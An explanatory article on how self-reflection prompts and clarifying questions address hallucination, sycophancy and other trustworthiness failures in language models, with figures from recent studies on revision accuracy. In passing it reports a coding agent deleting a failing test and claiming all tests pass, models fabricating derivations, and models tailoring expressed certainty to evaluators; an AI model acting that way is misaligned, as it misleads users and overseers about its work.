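# Self-reflection and clarifying questions as remedies for trustworthiness failures in large language models

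## Trustworthiness failures and the two proposed remedies

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do agents that write software or search the web for users. The models' answers are nearly always fluent and often right, but a reader usually cannot tell from an answer alone when it is wrong. Researchers often propose two remedies. The first is self-reflection, in which a model examines its own answers or actions. The second is asking the user clarifying questions about what they want before answering or acting.

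### How a fluent answer comes about

The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop compares a sentence with the world, unless the developer has added a tool such as web search.

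Developers set the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model over a huge body of text until it gives high probability to the words that come next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper of the same name, points out that this text carries no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers use human ratings and automatically graded tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

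Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it from enough text, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to labeling photographs of pets. A program can learn to sort the photographs into cats and dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, even a very good program will keep making mistakes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a proof, by comparing the task of writing with the task of judging. Take a pile of plausible texts, half of them valid and half random errors. Sort the pile with the model's own probabilities, counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous texts. Then

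err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the share of the pile that the sorting gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model and the training data each assign to texts above the threshold. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to push δ towards zero. A model whose probabilities cannot separate right birthdays from wrong ones must then produce wrong ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to give wrong dates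 for at least a fifth of birthdays.

### Kinds of failure

A trustworthiness failure is an output or action that a user would be wrong to rely on. The best-known kind is the confident falsehood, which researchers usually call a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a request for context.

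The literature distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a document or instruction that the user supplied. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers are not always random guesses. A model can repeat a common human misconception every time, in which case comparing several of its answers doesn't reveal the error.

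A model can also abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. For example, it may say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologise and agree when the user insists that it is Sydney. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can also be subtler. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) cites work in which models adjust their expressed certainty to what an evaluator seems to prefer.

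Some outputs fail even though every statement in them is true. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The request was underspecified: it left out something needed to answer it well or had several reasonable readings. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes three responses to such a request. The agent may ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or answer as if the request were complete. The last is a silent guess, because the answer gives no sign of the ambiguity. If the agent states its assumption, a user who meant landlines can see at once that the answer is about mobile phones.

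Biased output often arises the same way, when a model gives an answer even though the evidence supports none. The Bias Benchmark for QA, a test set, includes a question about which of two people, a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, likely planted the bomb. The answer key is "I don't know". A model that names either person is relying on a stereotype instead of evidence. Output can also be harmful without being biased, such as when a model recommends an unsafe dose of a medicine.

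A model can also fail to report its own mistakes. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails and then report that all tests pass. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models frequently fabricate a plausible derivation for a problem they cannot solve, and people have difficulty finding the faulty step. An unreported mistake makes any other failure worse because the user has no cue to check.

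### Why training can reward guessing

The proof about birthdays covers only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle move models some way in that direction. They argue that it has not gone further because of how developers grade models.

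Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including a request for clarification. A model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that says "I don't know" always scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This grading discourages models from admitting ignorance and from asking users what they meant.

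Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software-repair test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But under its rubric, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a "fair" reply that contains factual errors.

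The effect on a ranking can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported these results for two of its models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first, although its users would meet nearly three times as many falsehoods.

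To fix this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so guessing beats "I don't know" on average only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

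In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues showed that whether a method appears to help can depend on how answers are scored. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method even though it reduces false answers. When the researchers instead deducted a point for every error, the same procedure raised all four scores, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro.

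It is less clear how much of the problem grading explains. Ten benchmarks from public leaderboards do not show what a company rewards in training, and OpenAI itself grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Their influence is indirect, because developers choose data and models partly by these scores. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, can have a more direct effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if they favour confidence and length over accuracy, training will push a model towards detailed fabrication. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate training reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. So incentives do affect how often models guess, although nobody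 has measured how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks.

### Missing knowledge and missing intent

An assistant that stops guessing still needs a way to handle questions it cannot yet answer well. The remedy depends on where the missing information is.

A language model sometimes answers incorrectly even though it already has the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reached the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out letter by letter, which took more steps but no new information. Self-reflection assumes that many errors can be corrected in the same way.

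*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises an objection to self-correction by asking why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer the first time. One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that make a long formula true. Finding those values is hard, but anyone can check a proposed set by going through the formula.

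Reflection helps much less when the model never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Rereading "3 July" will not reveal the right date. At best, the model can change its answer to "I don't know", and even that requires some sign that it lacks the fact, such as the disagreement among the three dates.

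Missing intent is a separate problem. A model may have complete information about landlines and mobile phones and still be unable to determine which the user meant, whereas the user can say which in a word. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this distinction in the instructions for its question-asking component, which may ask one concise question about the user's intent but must not ask for data that the agent's tools can retrieve. The theory of Kalai and colleagues excludes errors caused by missing intent, because nobody can judge them from the request and the reply alone.

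Neither self-reflection nor clarifying questions can supply a fact that both the model and the user lack. If neither knows a stranger's birthday, for example, only a source outside the conversation can help, and for some questions no source exists.

Researchers separate intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises an answer using only its own judgement, from revision with external feedback. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether an answer is right, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a person's correction. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message is reflecting on its work, but its correction is not intrinsic because it uses external feedback. Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" in a critique of earlier studies, which had used the known correct answers to decide when a model should stop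 revising. Users do not have that help, since they would not need to ask if they already had the answer. Stav and colleagues point out that gains with external feedback do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes, which it must do before it can correct them. In the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University, who surveyed the field, describes error detection as the bottleneck.

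A user's reply to a clarifying question also gives the model outside information, but of a different kind. It shows what the user wants, not whether the model's eventual answer is correct.

### Trustworthy and trusted

Either remedy could change how an answer looks without changing its quality. A chatbot that says it has double-checked a wrong date may well seem more dependable than one that simply states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so one can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. The reverse happens when listeners discount a reliable speaker out of prejudice.

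Whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense is disputed. Durán and Pozzi analyse trust as reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment, and note that nobody feels betrayed by a light bulb. A thinner notion is enough for the failures described above: an output is trustworthy if it deserves reliance and trusted if people rely on it. Definitions in the technical literature vary. One recorded in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) is close to the concern here because it depends on whether a system can determine when it lacks the evidence to answer. Sun and colleagues ask for more: reasoning that people can follow, that reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and that ends in a realistic estimate of the chance of being right.

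That last demand is for calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c for every c. Calibrated confidence would let users trust each answer as much as it deserves and so avoid overreliance, which means accepting an output they should have rejected or checked.

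However, a well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it assigns 0% confidence to every answer. Some users also disregard low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better if the model withholds the answer.

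## How a model is prompted to question its own answer

Most methods of self-reflection need no change to the model. A developer sends the model its own answer with an instruction to check it. The methods differ in the number of passes, the text included in each pass, and the wording of the instruction. Researchers introduced the main methods in 2022 and 2023 for models that are now long out of date, but all of them were still in use in 2025 and 2026.

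### Answer, critique, revise

In the two-step form, the model receives a question and writes an answer. It then receives the question again, with that answer and an instruction to check it, and writes a final answer that keeps or changes the first. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call this direct refinement, because the model writes no separate feedback. Stav and colleagues used it in 2026 on SAT puzzles, with models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their second prompt tells the model to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier, go through the formula clause by clause, and then output either "VERIFIED CORRECT" or a corrected set of values.

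The three-step form adds a written critique between the answer and the revision. Stav and colleagues used it for harder reasoning questions, where they expected a separate critique to reveal specific gaps in the reasoning. Their critic prompt tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong. The model should flag an error only if it can identify a specific one, and it must not propose a new answer yet. If it finds nothing, it outputs "No errors found." The model then writes its final answer from a third prompt containing the question, the first answer and the critique.

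Self-Refine turns the three steps into a loop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, define it with two equations, where M is the model, x the task, y₀ the first draft and fb the feedback:

fbₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(refine prompt, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The model criticises its latest draft, then rewrites it with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. In one example, the first draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The model criticises this as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2 instead, which the next draft uses.

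Madaan and colleagues wrote example feedback that was specific and named an action. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Factual questions are a harder test than this task and most of their others, where one draft can be better than another without either being false.

### One question, two procedures

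*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for politicians born in New York City. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, but Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.

With the prompts that Huang and colleagues used, the three-step form would go as follows:

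1. **Answer.** The prompt is "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York." The model writes its list.
2. **Critique.** The model receives the question, the list and the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." It writes a critique.
3. **Revision.** The model receives everything so far and the instruction "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." It writes a new list.

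In a good critique, the model would point out where Clinton was born. But it writes the critique right after text that lists her as born in New York, and each token it produces depends on the text before it, so it might miss the error and object only that the list is too short. The revision would then add names and leave Clinton in.

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed Chain-of-Verification to avoid this. Their model, Llama 65B, had no special training in following instructions, so they prompted it with worked examples. Rewritten as instructions for a current chatbot, the prompts would look roughly like this:

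1. **Draft.** The prompt is the same question, and the model writes the same list.
2. **Plan.** The model receives the question, the list and an instruction such as "Write questions that would check each fact in this answer." It writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and a similar question for each other name.
3. **Check.** The model receives "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and nothing else. It answers Chicago. Separate prompts about Trump and Bloomberg produce Queens and Boston.
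4. **Revise.** The model receives the question, the list, and the checking questions with their answers, followed by "Rewrite the list so that it agrees with these facts." The new list keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

In the original prompts for the last step, the words "From another source" introduce the model's own answers to the checking questions, so the model treats them as outside evidence.

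The third step matters most. In the three-step form, the model judges Clinton's birthplace by sampling from p(birthplace | question, draft), and the draft contains the error. In Chain-of-Verification, it samples from p(birthplace | checking question), without the draft. The two answers can differ because a language model tends to repeat what is already in its context.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by varying how much the model could see. In the "joint" version, the model writes the checking questions and their answers together, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version (unrelated to the two-step form above), it answers all the questions together without the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. On list questions drawn from Wikipedia categories, 15% of the listed items were correct with the joint version, 21% with the two-step version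 and 22% with the factored version. On easier questions about people's birthplaces, the figures were 29%, 36% and 32%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hiding the draft, with little or nothing added by splitting up the questions. A fourth version, "factor+revise", adds a separate prompt for each check, where the model compares the new answer with the original claim. It did best on written biographies.

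The researchers also found that only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists of people by birthplace were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Recalling where a given person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given place, and the method exploits this difference. However, about three in ten checks were wrong, and a wrong check can remove a name that belonged on the list.

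Kamoi and colleagues therefore regard Chain-of-Verification as a special case. It suits answers that can be split into separate claims, each easier to check than the whole answer was to produce, but they note that many real tasks are not like this. A fresh prompt also does not help when the model lacks the fact in any context, as with Adam Kalai's birthday. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers without outside data, so it adds document retrieval, which means the correction is no longer intrinsic. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the tool-free version left errors about the formation energy of materials almost unchanged, at 29.5% compared with 31.3%.

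### Comparing several answers

Another way to question an answer is to ask for it again. In self-consistency, which dates from 2022, a developer puts the same question to the model many times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens that the reasoning varies. A program then picks the most common final answer:

ŷ = the y that maximises Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

Here yᵢ is the i-th sampled answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used 40 samples per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because, if the model is right more than half the time on a question, the right answer almost surely wins the vote once there are enough samples. The right answer can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. But if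 the model repeats the same misconception every time, the wrong answer wins.

Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction, because the model never looks at its earlier answers and a program compares them instead. It works best when answers are easy to match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, since two essays or two lists of politicians rarely agree word for word. It still matters a great deal for judging reflection, because it is the obvious alternative use of the same computing time.

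*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) calls self-consistency "widely-used", and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among current techniques for using more computation on an answer. Some newer variants keep the same steps but run them selectively. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), for example, one version of Self-Refine skips the second pass if the model's confidence is high enough. Reasoning models now also do some of this checking unprompted, within their long chains of thought.

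### How wording changes the task

The prompt "Find problems with your answer" implies that the answer has problems, whereas "Check whether your answer is right" leaves that open. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to respond to the first prompt by reporting a problem, even if nothing is wrong.

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) gives an example in which the wording of the prompt affected whether the model kept a correct answer. GPT-3.5 was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, with the options a tree, a jar, pet shops, a field and a tropical forest. It correctly chose the field. When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in other places, which is true but doesn't make the field a wrong answer. When told to improve its answer based on those problems, it switched to the tropical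 forest. When given a neutral prompt instead, to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept the field.

They argue that a loaded prompt causes extra changes that have little to do with whether the answer was right, and that such changes hurt any model that is usually right. Suppose a prompt makes a model switch a random share γ of its answers to another option. With k options and a starting accuracy of a, the expected change in accuracy is

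Δ = γ · [(1 − a)/(k − 1) − a]

If a model gets 84% of five-option questions right, switching 10% of its answers at random lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points. Real changes are not purely random, but the effect is in the same direction. On CommonSense QA, a set of such questions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.6% after the "find problems" prompts. It was 82.8% after a second set of prompts, which asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and 84.6% after a third set, which avoided both words.

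Neutral wording helps mostly by preventing damage. In the main comparison by Liu and colleagues, the most neutral prompts raised accuracy by only about one point or less on average for each of four models. No single wording works best on every task, either. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-2 to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 62% to 43.5%, while "Verify whether your answer is correct" lowered it only to 58%. On CommonSense QA the order reversed, with accuracy at 37.5% after the first prompt and 24% after the second. Both prompts look neutral to a human reader, so it is hard to predict from a prompt's text how a given model will react.

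The order of the reply can matter too. If the model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons cannot affect the verdict, and the model may just justify what it has already written. Liu and colleagues found slightly better results on CommonSense QA when GPT-3.5 reasoned first, though they could not reliably make it do so. The clause-by-clause SAT prompt puts the reasoning before the verdict.

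A yes/no checking question puts the claim under test back into the prompt, which partly undoes the benefit of hiding the draft. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT where John F. Kennedy Jr was born, it correctly answered Washington. When they asked "Was JFK Jr born in Boston, MA?", it answered yes, then named a Washington hospital as his birthplace in the next sentence. On the Wikipedia lists, 22% of the factored version's items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

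A prompt can also state what kinds of error to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), replacing a generic prompt with one that listed error types raised a model's detection of missing reasoning steps by 48 percentage points, with no extra false alarms on sound reasoning. Detection of contradictions and fabricated claims was above 75% under every wording. Listing error types takes little effort, but the person writing the prompt has to suspect the type of error in advance.

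"What are you unsure about in your answer?" is a different kind of request because it does not ask for a revision. In *Ask ChatGPT ‘What are you unsure about?’*, a September 2026 TechRadar article, Eric Hal Schwartz recommends it as an everyday follow-up. ChatGPT often pointed to an unstated assumption it had made earlier, and Schwartz could then supply the missing information. This is one user's experience, not a test. The question also presupposes some doubt, so a model may produce doubts about a good answer. The original answer stays in place, and the user decides what to do with the weak points, much as with a clarifying question asked after the answer instead of before it.

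### Prompts that give away part of the solution

Some prompts give the model information it could not have had on its own. The clearest case is the set-up that Huang and colleagues criticised, in which the model revises its first answer only if that answer was wrong. Because it never revises a right answer, it cannot change one to a wrong answer. The break rate is therefore zero by design, and accuracy can only stay level or rise.

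On multiple-choice questions, telling a model to try again after a mistake also rules out an option. Someone guessing blindly among five options is right 20% of the time, and two more guesses after mistakes raise that to 60% without any reflection. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the set-up with up to two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSense QA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce most of that gain. The model got 24.2% of questions wrong at first, and two random picks from the four remaining options would fix half of those, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

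The maths version of Self-Refine has the same problem. Its example feedback starts with a statement that the code above contains an error, and Madaan and colleagues used the correct answer to decide when to continue the loop. In ordinary use, that prompt would have to follow every answer, including the correct ones.

A feedback prompt can also include task instructions that the first prompt lacked. In another Self-Refine experiment, ChatGPT had to write text that used 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt. Coverage was then 82% on the first attempt, and the Self-Refine prompts lowered it to 75%. Kamoi and colleagues call comparisons like the original one unfair, because the gain may come entirely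 from better instructions. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no task information missing from the first prompt.

### What each procedure costs

Every extra pass takes more time and money. The table lists the number of calls for a single question, where a call is one prompt and one reply. In the rows for Chain-of-Verification, n is the number of checking questions.

| Procedure | Calls | What the model reads in later calls |
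|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 2 | Question and draft |
| Three-step | 3, plus 2 for each further round | Question, draft and critique |
| Self-Refine, four rounds | up to 9 | Question and, when refining, all earlier drafts and feedback |
| Chain-of-Verification, joint | 3 | Question, draft and checks |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | 3 + n | Only the checking question during checks; everything at the end |
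| Chain-of-Verification, factor+revise | 3 + 2n | As above, plus each claim beside its check |
| Self-consistency | one per sample, often 40 | Only the question |

The number of calls is a rough guide to token use, because calls differ in length. Over four rounds of Self-Refine, the refine prompts contain one, two, three and then four pairs of draft and feedback, so the model reads ten pairs in total. Token use also varies by task. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Self-Refine used 1.4 times as many tokens as a direct answer on school maths and 2.7 times as many on programming, while a pipeline of several agents used close to 30 times as many. The version that skips the second pass when confidence is high skipped it on 163 of 164 programming problems and used about as many tokens as answering once. Waiting time matters as well. Self-consistency samples can run in parallel, as can factored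 checks, but a critique cannot start until there is a draft.

Almost any method improves with more computation, so a fair comparison uses the same amount for each method. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. After one round, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% on school maths, slightly above the 82.5% from a vote among three independent answers. But the debate used six responses, and a vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%.

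Comparing methods by number of responses is imprecise if some responses are longer than others. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts the tokens each method uses. It draws one large pool of answers per question, uses the pool to calculate how accurate voting would be at every token count, and compares each method with voting at exactly the same count. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, voting was more accurate than both Self-Refine and Reflexion. Reflexion is a 2023 method in which the model writes a short note on what went wrong and then starts again.

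A tight limit on length can also affect the result. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Reflexion often hit the limit because it rewrites the whole solution. With the limit doubled, it came within a point of the paper's own method on one of three models. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) likewise finds that additional rounds of refinement help only with a larger token window, and that the gains are small for the extra computation.

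Reflection can look better than it is when the baseline uses a lot of compute, just as it can when the baseline uses very little. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide when to refine, reports using 62 to 286 times fewer tokens than a vote among 512 answers. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the benefit of voting starts to level off at around 40 samples, so a smaller vote might achieve much of that saving.

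## What a second pass does to accuracy

When a model revises a set of answers, it corrects some errors and introduces others. Accuracy rises if it corrects more than it introduces. The number of answers that were right to begin with limits how many of each it can make, so the same revision procedure can help one model and hurt another.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let p be the share of questions that a model gets right on its first pass. The fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that the second pass makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed:

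accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this formula in slightly different notation. Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − p)f − pb

This is positive only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p). The bar rises steeply with first-pass accuracy:

| First-pass accuracy | f/b must exceed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.54 |
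| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

For a second pass to raise accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time must fix its errors at more than nine times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the second pass makes 5% of those right answers wrong. It loses 45 right answers, so it must fix at least 46 of its 100 errors to improve.

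Solving for p instead gives a break-even accuracy, f/(f + b). Revision helps a model that starts below this level and hurts one that starts above it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and broke 8.3% of its right ones, which puts its break-even accuracy at 84%. It started at 71.0% and rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2% of its right answers and had a higher break-even accuracy, 88%, but it started above that, at 93.6%, and fell to 92.1%.

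Changing the prompt can change both rates, usually in the same direction. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the question again, Llama3-8B had a fix rate of 29% and a break rate of 9%, averaged over three tests. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the rates to 15% and 4%, and one that told the model to look for errors raised them to 49% and 32%. By these averages, the last prompt would improve accuracy only for a model whose first answers are right less than about 60% of the time.

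Adding more rounds of revision does not remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula repeatedly and shows that, if the two rates stay constant, the chance of a right answer converges to the break-even level, f/(f + b). Most of the change comes in the early rounds. On *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of puzzles whose rules are unfamiliar to the model, up to five rounds of revision raised accuracy by an average of 10.36%, with little improvement after the second.

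### Five recent models on puzzles, exams and word games

Stav and colleagues published the counts needed to work this out for models from 2025 and 2026. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and "Gemini Pro". "Gemini Pro" refers to two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study and the researchers finished with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were SAT logic puzzles, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games.

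On the 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 140 right, or 35.0%. The second pass fixed 51 answers (12.75% of all questions) and broke 53 (13.25%), which left 138 right, or 34.5%. Its fix rate was 19.6% (51 of the 260 wrong answers), and its break rate was 37.9% (53 of the 140 right answers). The ratio of fix rate to break rate was 0.52, just short of the 0.54 needed to break even. The net loss of two questions is too small to mean much, but about a quarter of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

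On SAT, the same model first solved 177 of 234 puzzles. The second pass fixed 42 of the 57 failures (17.9% of all puzzles) and broke no correct answers, so accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. When a second pass introduces no errors, any fix raises accuracy, however accurate the model already is.

The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent, for the tests with right and wrong answers.

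| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple-choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

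Counting the word games, scores rose in 31 of 35 combinations of model and test, and 19 of those rises were statistically significant. The second pass did especially well on the SAT, where Stav and colleagues report that it removed about 66% of errors on average. The accuracies in the table give an average of 69%, or 57% if the errors of all five models are pooled. Gemini Pro raises the average because it corrected all of its errors, though it had only about seven. No model changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of all SAT items, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE.

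The likely reason is that checking a SAT answer gives a definite result. If every clause is true, the model has no reason to change the answer. If any clause is false, the answer is wrong and that clause needs repair.

The gains on HLE look different. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. DeepSeek V3.1's gain was statistically significant, but it lost 63% of its right answers and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. On questions with five options, a model that abandoned 63% of its answers and picked another option at random would correct about 16% of its errors. Random switching corrects fewer errors when there are more options, so the comparison is rough. Still, this kind of gain is weak evidence that the model recognised its mistakes.

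In the word games, a move is usually better or worse rather than right or wrong. Codenames requires a one-word clue that leads a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved, so frequent replacement isn't always harmful.

To find out what predicts a gain, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each BBEH task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain across models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns or does what, gained 16.2 percentage points. Movie recommendation lost 4.3 points and sarcasm detection lost 3.4. First-pass accuracy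 had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so within this collection, differences in fix and break rates mattered more than starting accuracy.

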